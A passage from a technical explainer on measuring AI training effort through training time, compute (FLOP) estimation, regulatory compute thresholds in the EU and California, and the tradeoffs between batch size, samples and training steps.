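The best-known claim about training time is probably that AlphaZero learned chess in four hours. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, when it had completed 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games played by then at about 20 million, which fits a steady rate over the whole run.

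AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, according to ratings based on games played at one second per move. The version that played a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, without losing a game, had trained for the full nine hours, on 44 million games.

Both figures also leave out the amount of hardware. Training used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the network, so nine hours came to about 45,600 chip-hours, including about 20,300 in the first four hours. DeepMind later said that one of the game-generating chips ran a trained network roughly as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. By that comparison, one Titan V would need about 2.3 years to generate the games from the first four hours and over five years to generate all of them.

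AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 every second. It spent 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 80 moves took 3.2 seconds. About 4,300 games were therefore in progress at any moment, nearly one for each of the 5,000 chips. Played one after another at that speed, the games would have taken about four and a half years.

The nine hours also exclude earlier research, including the work on AlphaGo Zero that supplied most of AlphaZero's settings. Rerun similarly benefited from the work on the original OpenAI Five. The length of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to how quickly another team could develop a comparable system from scratch.

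Published training times can also change between accounts of the same system. Silver and colleagues first reported that AlphaZero trained for 34 hours on Go. A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported 13 days, over nine times as long. The time AlphaZero needed to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol rose from 8 hours to 30. VentureBeat lists 16 chips for training the network in the later account, compared with 64 in the first. Having fewer chips might explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because chess took nine hours in both accounts. Anyone who quotes a time for Go should say which account it comes from.

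### Speed contests

In a speed contest, organisers set a task and a level of performance, and entrants try to reach that level in the shortest time. The NanoGPT speedrun from the first section also fixes the hardware at 8 chips. Most larger contests let entrants choose how much hardware to use.

DAWNBench, an early example, included the task of training a system to sort the photographs in ImageNet to a fixed level of performance. According to figures that Dorner cites, the training time fell from 10 days and 4 hours to 18 minutes between October 2017 and September 2018, a factor of about 800. The cost fell by a factor of only about nine. The winning team must therefore have paid nearly 90 times as much per minute of computing, which suggests that much of the gain came from using more or faster machines at once.

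Another entry in the same contest focused on cost and reduced it by a factor of 184, measured from one of the first entries, which cost $2,323. Measured from another first entry, which cost $1,113, the reduction was a factor of 88. Improvements in wall-clock time can also depend on which first entry is used as the baseline, especially when the early entrants had made little effort to be fast.

The main contest today is MLPerf Training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes it as measuring how fast a system can train a range of models to a target level of accuracy. The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. Its tasks include training language models, image generators and systems that recommend products, and applying reinforcement learning to models that have already had their main training.

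NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new 72-chip rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to twice the performance of its previous generation, Blackwell Ultra. *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the rack set records on six of the seven tasks with the same number of chips as its predecessor. Comparing equal numbers of chips removes one of the main causes of misleading results, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from faster chips and how much from better software. Chips of different generations may also differ in price and power use.

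Other entries in the round were much larger. Nvidia runs used up to 10,240 chips, according to the headline of Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on Nvidia's. The fastest time on a task shows how far an entrant could spread the work across chips, but it may come from a less efficient system with more of them. A buyer choosing between two kinds of chip would learn more from entries that used the same number of chips.

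The times can be only a few minutes. 凤凰网's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the previous round in June, gives two results from runs on 8,192 Nvidia chips. The cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, to the target in 2.02 minutes. Microsoft did the same for the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 7.07 minutes. The runs used about 276 and 965 chip-hours, so a single chip working at the same rate would need about 11 days for the first and 40 days for the second.

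The contest's seven-minute time for Llama 3.1 must cover only a small fraction of the model's original training. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6e25 FLOP by the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Doing this in 7.07 minutes would require each of the 8,192 chips to sustain about 1e19 FLOP/s, some 26,000 times the speed of the chips in the first section's invented run. Newer chips are faster than those, but nowhere near that fast. The contest's times are useful for comparing computer systems, but they don't show how long a developer needs to produce a new model.

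### Simulated robots and real ones

Parallel simulation can give a robot months of practice in minutes. Suppose an engineer simulates 4,096 walking robots on one computer, each moving at normal speed and making 50 decisions per second. After 20 minutes, the robots have made about 246 million decisions and gained 1,365 hours, or 57 days, of experience. If the simulation ran at ten times normal speed, the same experience would take two minutes.

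Real simulators can be faster still. One setup that Dorner cites produced up to 2.4 million frames per second in a three-dimensional test environment. At 60 frames per second, a billion frames is 193 days of normal play, which that setup could generate in about seven minutes. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a block using the same training software as for *Dota 2*. The training took place entirely in simulation, and the developers then ran the result on a physical robot.

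Now suppose the engineer has no usable simulator and only one physical robot. Collecting the same 1,365 hours of experience would take 57 days of continuous movement, or 171 days at eight hours per day. Ten robots on the eight-hour schedule would need only about 17 days, but the engineer would have to buy and maintain them. Faster chips would hardly help, because they wouldn't make the robot fall or stand up faster. With one physical robot that moves at normal speed, experience time and wall-clock time are the same apart from breaks for repairs and charging.

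A method that needs half as much experience saves 28 days with one real robot working continuously, but only ten minutes in the simulation. Training time in simulation is therefore a poor guide to how long the same method would take on a physical machine. Simulation can also leave out details of the real world, and then some of the practice won't carry over.

### When the calendar is the right measure

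Wall-clock time is the right measure whenever someone has to wait for the result and can't shorten the wait by adding hardware, as with physical robots or experiments whose steps must happen in order. Suppose a system learns to design battery materials, each test takes a week, and the laboratory can run 50 tests at once. If the system needs 20 rounds of tests, each based on the results of the last, it will need 20 weeks. More computing won't shorten the tests, and more equipment will help only if the system can learn enough from larger rounds to need fewer of them.

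The training of OpenAI Five had a milder version of this problem. Some games took up to two hours on the training machines. Waiting for complete games from the latest version before each update would have limited the system to one update every two hours, no matter how many games ran in parallel. At first, the engineers waited for games to finish before collecting the data, but kept updating the model while the games ran. The data were then up to several hours old when they arrived, and training on them was often useless or even harmful because the model had since changed.

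In the final design, each game sent its data after every 34 seconds of play, which took about a minute at half speed. This worked because the system received rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources, as well as for the final result. An experiment that produces no information until it ends can't be divided up like this.

Tests against people also have to run at human speed. To estimate AlphaStar's strength, DeepMind had it play people on the game's public servers, where matches took about ten minutes. DeepMind stopped one series of games before the rating had levelled off, because AlphaStar's identity had become known. Thousands of simulated matches could run in the time of one such game, but they couldn't measure how the system would do against people.

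Deadlines are another reason to consider wall-clock time. OpenAI switched its system to a new version of *Dota 2* eight days before the match against the world champions. A fresh run would have taken about two months, so the team continued training the existing system on the new version. AlphaStar's developers faced a similar problem when the publisher of *StarCraft II* changed the set of maps a few weeks before testing. Training had taken 44 days, and instead of retraining the system, they tested it only on the four maps that remained from the old set.

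Companies also have deadlines. Koparkar gives the example of fraud detection systems, which have to adapt to new threats as they appear. A system that takes a month to retrain will always be at least a month behind those threats, even if its training is cheap and uses little data. Shorter runs also let developers try more ideas in the same amount of time, since they often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next.

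AlphaStar may have lost a match because a fixed date limited its training. In January 2019, DeepMind had a new version play live against MaNa, who had lost all five earlier games. MaNa beat this version, which had to move its view around the map like a human player and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa suspects that the main causes were the difficulty of controlling the view and the lack of training time. More chips might have given the system more practice in those seven days, but only up to a limit that a later section explains.

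## Training compute, and how the other measures convert into it

Researchers can calculate training compute directly from a model's size and the number of samples it processed, or estimate it from which chips the developer used and for how long. The two methods are prone to different errors, so it is worth using both where possible.

### Counting the operations

Most of a language model's parameters are multipliers. As a token passes through the model, each parameter multiplies one number, and the chip adds the result to a running total. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. For each one, the chip calculates how the parameter affected the error and also how the number it multiplied did, because the earlier layers of the model need that result. Each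 calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations. Together they make up the 6 operations in the rule from the first section:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The number of tokens must include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, give an example. An unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. It processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took a little over 1.5e23 FLOP. Counting only unique tokens would give a result 164 times too small.

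The rule works only if each parameter is used in one multiplication per token, and there are several exceptions. Some parameters aren't used in any multiplication. The first transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training. The rule gives 9.6e18 FLOP, but Epoch AI gets 7.0e18 by adding up the operations in each layer. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers without any arithmetic. If those parameters are left out, the rule gives 6.8e18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables usually hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

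In image networks, by contrast, each parameter may be used in many multiplications. The first layer of DQN, the early Atari system, has 3,072 parameters by OpenAI's count but applies them at 400 positions on the screen, which takes about 1.2 million multiplications per image. For such systems, one has to count the operations in a forward pass layer by layer, then multiply by 3 to include the backward pass.

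A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameter count in the rule is therefore the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a typical token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 18.

The rule also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the model's input. As a share of the rule's result, this extra work is roughly the length of the input in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384. For most of its training, it used inputs of 8,192 tokens, for which the extra work adds about 4%. By the end, it used inputs of 131,072 tokens,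 for which the extra work adds about two-thirds. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines says that the rule is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the input length, a test almost any model would pass. The footnote seems to contain a mistake, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites uses the width instead of the number of parameters.

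Some papers report multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, so their figures need doubling to give FLOP. For ResNet, an image recognition system, OpenAI starts from 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image. Multiplying by 2 to count the operations separately, by 3 for the forward and backward passes, by 1.2 million images and by 128 epochs gives about 1.05e19 FLOP. OpenAI states the result as 0.117 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP, the work of a machine that performs 1e15 operations per second for a day.

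### Estimating from chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 chip-hours on V100 chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

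2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Epoch AI had to guess the utilisation and the number format, because OpenAI had published neither. It puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Assuming 50% would raise its estimate for ImageGPT by two-thirds, to 1.35e22 FLOP.

A small run can exceed that range. The nanochat run from the first section sustained about 2e14 FLOP/s per chip against a peak of about 3e14, a utilisation of roughly two-thirds. It used only eight chips, so they probably lost little time communicating.

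Chips may also do work that the operation count leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 instead of 6. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. Without a correction for it, an estimate based on how busy the chips were could be a third too high.

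OpenAI compared the two methods, counting operations and chip time, in an early analysis of training compute, assuming 33% utilisation for most systems. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for between five and six days, the results were within 10% of each other. Among the five systems OpenAI estimated both ways, the largest gap was for a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, where chip time gave about 40% more than counting operations. The methods agreed well, given that OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

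Compute estimates based on chip time can be badly wrong, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. "Model H" is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained using 370,000 hours of H100 chip time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5e23 FLOP. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that would require about 110 trillion training tokens, which is hard to believe. The description matches Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta reported up to 9 trillion tokens. If that is the model, counting operations gives about 7e22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the Commission's figure. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation or spent much of their time on other work.

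### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

The measures can give different comparisons, as two well-documented language models from 2024 show. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100 chips and 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Meta's technical report and model card. The main training of DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, 2,048 H800 chips and 2.664 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same speed for the arithmetic used in training but slower links between chips.

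Counting operations gives:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8e25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP

The chip-time estimates use each chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is 9.89e14 FLOP/s for both chips. Meta reported a utilisation of 38–43%, so the table assumes 40% for both models.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
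| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Days, if all chips ran throughout | 78 | 54 |
| FLOP, counting operations | 3.8e25 | 3.3e24 |
| FLOP, from chip time at 16-bit speed | 4.4e25 | 3.8e24 |
| FLOP, from chip time at 8-bit speed | – | 7.6e24 |

The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, and their training times differ by a factor of less than 1.5, but Llama 3.1 used over 11 times as much compute. Epoch AI lists nearly the same figures, 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 and 3.4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The difference in compute comes almost entirely from the number of active parameters, which is 11 times larger in Llama 3.1. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would give 6e25 FLOP and wrongly suggest that it took more compute than Llama 3.1.

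For both models, estimating compute from chip time, assuming 40% of peak 16-bit speed, gives about 16% more than counting operations. The operation counts imply that the chips averaged about 35% of peak. For Llama 3.1, part of the gap comes from time lost to interruptions. Meta recorded 466 of them in 54 days, though the chips were still training for more than 90% of that period. The chip-hours may also include later rounds of training, and the operation-counting rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the 40% assumption may be wrong, since DeepSeek's report gives no utilisation figure.

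The number format causes a larger disagreement. An H100 or H800 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit numbers are less precise. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy multiplication and more precise formats elsewhere. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak gives an estimate of 7.6e24 FLOP, more than twice the operation count. The operation count is clearly the better estimate here, since DeepSeek published the number of tokens and active parameters. Epoch AI also prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

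Neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts the count for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If Meta could have trained Llama 3.1 entirely with 8-bit numbers, it might ideally have needed half the chip-hours, but the training compute would have been the same. FLOP counts are therefore an unreliable guide to cost when developers use different number formats.

### How uncertain the estimates are

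Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three ratings, which it treats as 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The rating reflects whichever of the entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than the rating indicates.

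A missing utilisation figure alone leaves an estimate in the "Confident" group, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. A missing number format can add more uncertainty. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised multiplication circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute by a factor of four, which puts the estimate in the "Likely" group.

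Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1e25 FLOP, and gives this as an example of a speculative estimate because OpenAI didn't publish the details and the inputs come from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7e23 to 6.5e26, so the highest plausible value is nearly a thousand times the lowest. Such an estimate may still be useful on a chart that covers many factors of ten, but it is too uncertain to show whether one model used twice as much compute as another.

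### Circular estimates

When developers publish almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its compute from test scores. For each test, it uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating score to compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It combines the results from many tests and checks how well the method predicts held-out scores.

This can give a reasonable guess at compute, but it can't show how compute affects test scores, since the estimate is already based on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these figures from such analyses and records the estimation method in its database so that they can.

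The same figures can also hide improvements in training methods. Suppose earlier models needed 2e25 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a developer finds a way to reach it with 1e25. If the developer keeps the compute secret, the curve will give an estimate of 2e25, and the data won't show that compute efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI reduced this problem for leading models from 2024 by comparing them only with models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. The estimate will still be too high if the new model is more efficient than all of them.

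Converting sample counts into compute can also be circular, because the counts may themselves have been calculated from compute. Epoch AI's table of language models lists 23 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, two mixture-of-experts models that OpenAI released together in August 2025. The table gives no source for these counts, and OpenAI's model card mentions only "trillions of tokens". Epoch AI probably calculated them from compute. Dividing each model's listed compute by six times its active parameters (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion) gives 25 trillion and 160 trillion tokens, within about a tenth of the listed values. The larger listed count is also over four times that of any other model in the table, and it would be odd for a developer to train two sister models on such different amounts of text.

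The compute figures seem to be based on chip time. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model. The chips would have had to run at about a third of their 8-bit peak speed, or an unusually high two-thirds of their 16-bit peak, to perform the listed 4.9e24 FLOP in that time. If training ran at 40% of the 16-bit peak, the compute would be 3.0e24 FLOP, and the implied token count would fall from 160 trillion to 98 trillion. So researchers who use the 150 trillion tokens as evidence of how much text developers have found are probably relying on a guess about chip speed.

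### Which computation to include

Both methods require deciding which work counts as part of the training run. There is little to decide for a model that reads fixed text once, but the choice can change the total by a factor of hundreds for a system that produces its own data.

AlphaZero's chess training is an extreme case, in which self-play took an estimated 300-plus times as much compute as the parameter updates. Self-play involved nearly 3 trillion simulations, each taking roughly one forward pass. The updates processed 2.9 billion positions, each taking as much compute as three forward passes, for a total equivalent to about 9 billion forward passes. An estimate that left out self-play would therefore miss more than 99% of the training compute.

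For DQN, the same choice hardly matters. OpenAI's estimate of about 2.4e15 FLOP covers 5 million updates on 32 samples each and leaves out the forward passes used for play. At one decision per update, those passes would add about 1%.

Language models that learn from their own output fall between these cases. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the samples are equally long and the same model is used for generation and training, generating them takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations per parameter for each token of a sample's length, and training on the best 10 takes 10 × 6 = 60. Counting only the training would include less than a quarter of the total. The Commission wants developers to count all 100 samples when they check a model against the Commission's higher threshold, since they had to generate them all to find the best 10. The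 same reasoning applies to rollouts in reinforcement learning, including the failed ones.

Failed training runs are harder to classify. A developer may try many settings before the final run and keep only what the engineers learned. Counting these runs gives a better estimate of the compute used by the whole project, but a worse estimate of the compute needed to repeat the final run. A similar choice arises for the teacher in distillation, because the student inherits the teacher's training without repeating it. When comparing learning methods, it is usually best to count all the compute that produced the system's training data or changed its parameters, and to list failed runs and teachers separately.

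### The rules in Europe and California

These choices have legal consequences, because some laws require extra safeguards for models above a training compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the counts above, Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

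Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out compute for work that only informed the engineers, such as failed experiments, and for tests of the finished model. They can also leave out compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or a separate model that scores the main model's answers.

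SB 53 has a much shorter definition. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It contains no rule about synthetic data or failed experiments. Rollouts probably count as part of reinforcement learning, but a developer who generates text for ordinary training would have little guidance on whether to count the compute used to generate it.

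Epoch AI's database, which serves research instead of regulation, has a separate column for the compute used in fine-tuning.

| Computation | Epoch AI | EU, 10^25 threshold | California, 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | included | included | included |
| Later fine-tuning | separate column | included | included |
| Generating private training data | no rule in its estimation guide | included, even if discarded | not mentioned |
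| Failed experiments | no rule in its estimation guide | left out | not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | no rule in its estimation guide | left out | not mentioned |

Suppose a company uses 8e24 FLOP on its main training run, 1.5e24 on generating private training text and 1e24 on fine-tuning. It also uses 4e24 on failed experiments and 3e25 on training a teacher model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the first three items count, for a total of 1.05e25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The whole project used 4.45e25 FLOP. Epoch AI might list the model at 8e24 FLOP and record the fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

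The company could get below the European threshold by publishing its synthetic text. The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The count would then fall to 9e24, though the model would be the same. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30%, which is larger than the difference between these two totals. A model this close to the threshold could fall on either side for reasons unrelated to its capabilities.

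The Commission also uses a narrower definition of training compute for a lower threshold. As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language or, from text, images or video. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. In the example with 100 samples, this appears to mean counting the 60 operations but not the other 200. The same model can therefore have two training compute figures under the same guidelines.

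Companies that modify someone else's model also need to know how much compute was used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3e25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on the 10 million tokens of medical text from an earlier example would take 2.4e19 FLOP, about half a million times less.

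The number of models above a compute threshold also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model. A regulator who used the same compute figures but counted every released version separately would find more models above the threshold.

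The guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. It must also adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were then expected to pass the threshold within months. California's Department of Technology must review the definition each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

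### What compute leaves out

Compute is popular partly because it is easier to measure than the alternatives. OpenAI's early analysis attributes progress in AI to three factors, better methods, data and compute, and notes that the first two are hard to track. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

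The formula does not depend on what the data contain. The invented run in the first section would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP whether the text consisted of textbooks or random letters. Compute is also a poor measure of how widely a model can be used. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is not a general-purpose model, even though it used ten times the compute threshold in the Commission's test.

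A compute threshold also doesn't account for gains in compute efficiency. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 90.2% to Llama's 73.8%. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek-V3, because its later training used answers from DeepSeek's R1 models, whose own training isn't included in the 3.3e24 FLOP. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well or better on these tests with less than a tenth of Llama's counted compute. The AI Act's presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. To apply the stricter rules to DeepSeek-V3, the Commission would have to designate it individually, based on its capabilities or impact.

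## Exchanging samples, time and compute

Designers partly choose how many samples a system needs. They can often reach the same performance with fewer samples by using more compute on each one, or finish sooner by using more samples. A system's sample efficiency therefore reflects one of several possible tradeoffs, and two teams using the same learning method can report very different figures.

### Samples for time

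In the first section's example, using ten times as many chips ideally made a run ten times shorter. Developers usually make use of extra chips by enlarging the batch, so that the same amount of text takes fewer training steps. This works only up to a certain batch size. The same limit applies to how much additional chips could have helped the version of AlphaStar that trained for seven days.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why doubling the batch size helps less as the batch grows. Each training step uses a batch of samples to estimate how the loss depends on each parameter. A single sample gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more samples reduces the noise. When the batch is small, noise dominates the estimate, so doubling the batch makes the step about twice as useful. When the batch is very large, any two batches would give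 nearly the same estimate, so doubling the batch improves the step very little.

For a model with a single parameter, the argument takes only a few lines. Let g be the true slope of the loss, h its curvature, and σ² the variance of the slope from one sample to the next. Averaging over a batch of b samples reduces the variance to σ²/b. If the computer moves the parameter by ε times the estimated slope, the loss falls on average by

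εg² − ½ε²h(g² + σ²/b)

The first term is the progress made, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

(g²/2h) / (1 + n/b), where n = σ²/g²

A batch of n samples therefore makes half as much progress per step as an unlimited batch would. If n stays the same throughout training, the number of steps S and the number of samples E needed to reach a given performance are

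S = Smin × (1 + n/b)

E = b × S = Emin × (1 + b/n), where Emin = n × Smin

Smin is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and Emin is the number of samples needed with a tiny one. Combining the two equations removes the batch size:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is Emin/Smin, where Emin is the minimum number of samples and Smin is the minimum number of steps. A run with this batch size takes twice both minimums.

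Suppose a language model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens to reach its target. Its critical batch size is then 1 million tokens. If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that every step takes one second, the options are:

| Batch | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 110,000 | 11 billion | 30.6 hours |
| 250,000 tokens | 50,000 | 12.5 billion | 13.9 hours |
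| 1 million tokens | 20,000 | 20 billion | 5.6 hours |
| 4 million tokens | 12,500 | 50 billion | 3.5 hours |
| 16 million tokens | 10,625 | 170 billion | 3.0 hours |

Increasing the batch size from 100,000 tokens to 1 million makes the run 5.5 times faster but uses 1.8 times as many tokens. Increasing it again to 4 million saves only about two more hours and uses 2.5 times as many tokens as at 1 million. Compute rises in proportion to the tokens used, because the model's size is fixed. Depending on the batch size, the developer could truthfully report 11 billion or 170 billion tokens for the same model, method and final performance.

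McCandlish and colleagues tested the curve on tasks including sorting images, modelling text and playing games. They trained each system with a range of batch sizes and tuned the size of the parameter changes for each batch size. The curve fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million observations, for *Dota 2*. The *Dota 2* figure is a lower bound, because the team lacked the resources to test the full range. This high value helps explain why OpenAI Five could make good use of so many parallel games.

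The derivation treats n as constant, but McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grows at least tenfold during a run. As the model improves, the true slope shrinks while the noise stays roughly the same, so estimating the slope accurately takes more samples. The critical batch size therefore also depends on the developer's target performance.

### Critical batch sizes of language models

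Several teams have since measured the critical batch size of language models directly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. When they increased the text in proportion to the model's size, their fitted critical batch size rose from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. When they trained every model on the same 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size hardly changed with model size. Training a single model on more text raised it about as much as increasing both text and model size. The critical batch size therefore seems to depend far more on the amount of text than on the size of the model.

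*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same relationship with a different training method. In both studies, the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. A developer who quadruples the text can therefore double the batch but still needs about twice as many steps, so adding chips can't keep the training time constant as the amount of text grows.

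The studies define the critical batch size differently, so their absolute figures are not directly comparable. Bergsma and colleagues use the 2018 definition, in which a run at the critical batch size processes twice the minimum number of samples. Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% more steps than perfect scaling requires. On the 2018 curve, a run reaches 20% extra samples at a fifth of the critical batch size, so the two definitions could give values for the same model that differ by about a factor of five.

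In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved versions of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each one with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They recorded the largest batch size that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. This size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models.

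This pattern suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. Merrill and colleagues tried this with the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice. The run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly better loss. They also tested the 2018 paper's recommended shortcut, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the slopes. The estimates for their models were too low by several orders of magnitude, so it is safer to measure the critical batch size with training runs.

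The 2018 curve is also wrong for very small batches. It implies that a batch of one sample always uses the fewest samples, but in practice the loss gets worse below a certain batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps to a large public set of training runs. For 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a best batch of about 450,000 tokens, and the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span roughly a factor of four. For the nanochat run's 11.2 billion tokens, it gives about 325,000 tokens per batch. The run used 524,288, which should have wasted little compute.

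Developers who want to shorten training can also use a smaller model and train it on more text. Bergsma and colleagues compared models of 266 million parameters, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with models of 610 million parameters, trained on 20. With large batches, the smaller models did better for the time and compute they used. They processed more text, which raised their critical batch size, and each token took less arithmetic. This approach is less sample-efficient but saves both time and compute.

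### More updates from the same play

In reinforcement learning, designers often want the opposite exchange, because real play may be hard to obtain. The simplest way to save samples is to replay stored data more often. EfficientZero, for example, used each stored decision about 300 times.

Replay suits methods that learn to predict how much reward will follow an action. These methods can still learn from old play because such a prediction can be useful no matter which version of the system chose the action. Methods that directly reinforce the system's current behaviour depend more on fresh data. OpenAI Five's engineers, for instance, found that data only a few hours old could be useless or harmful.

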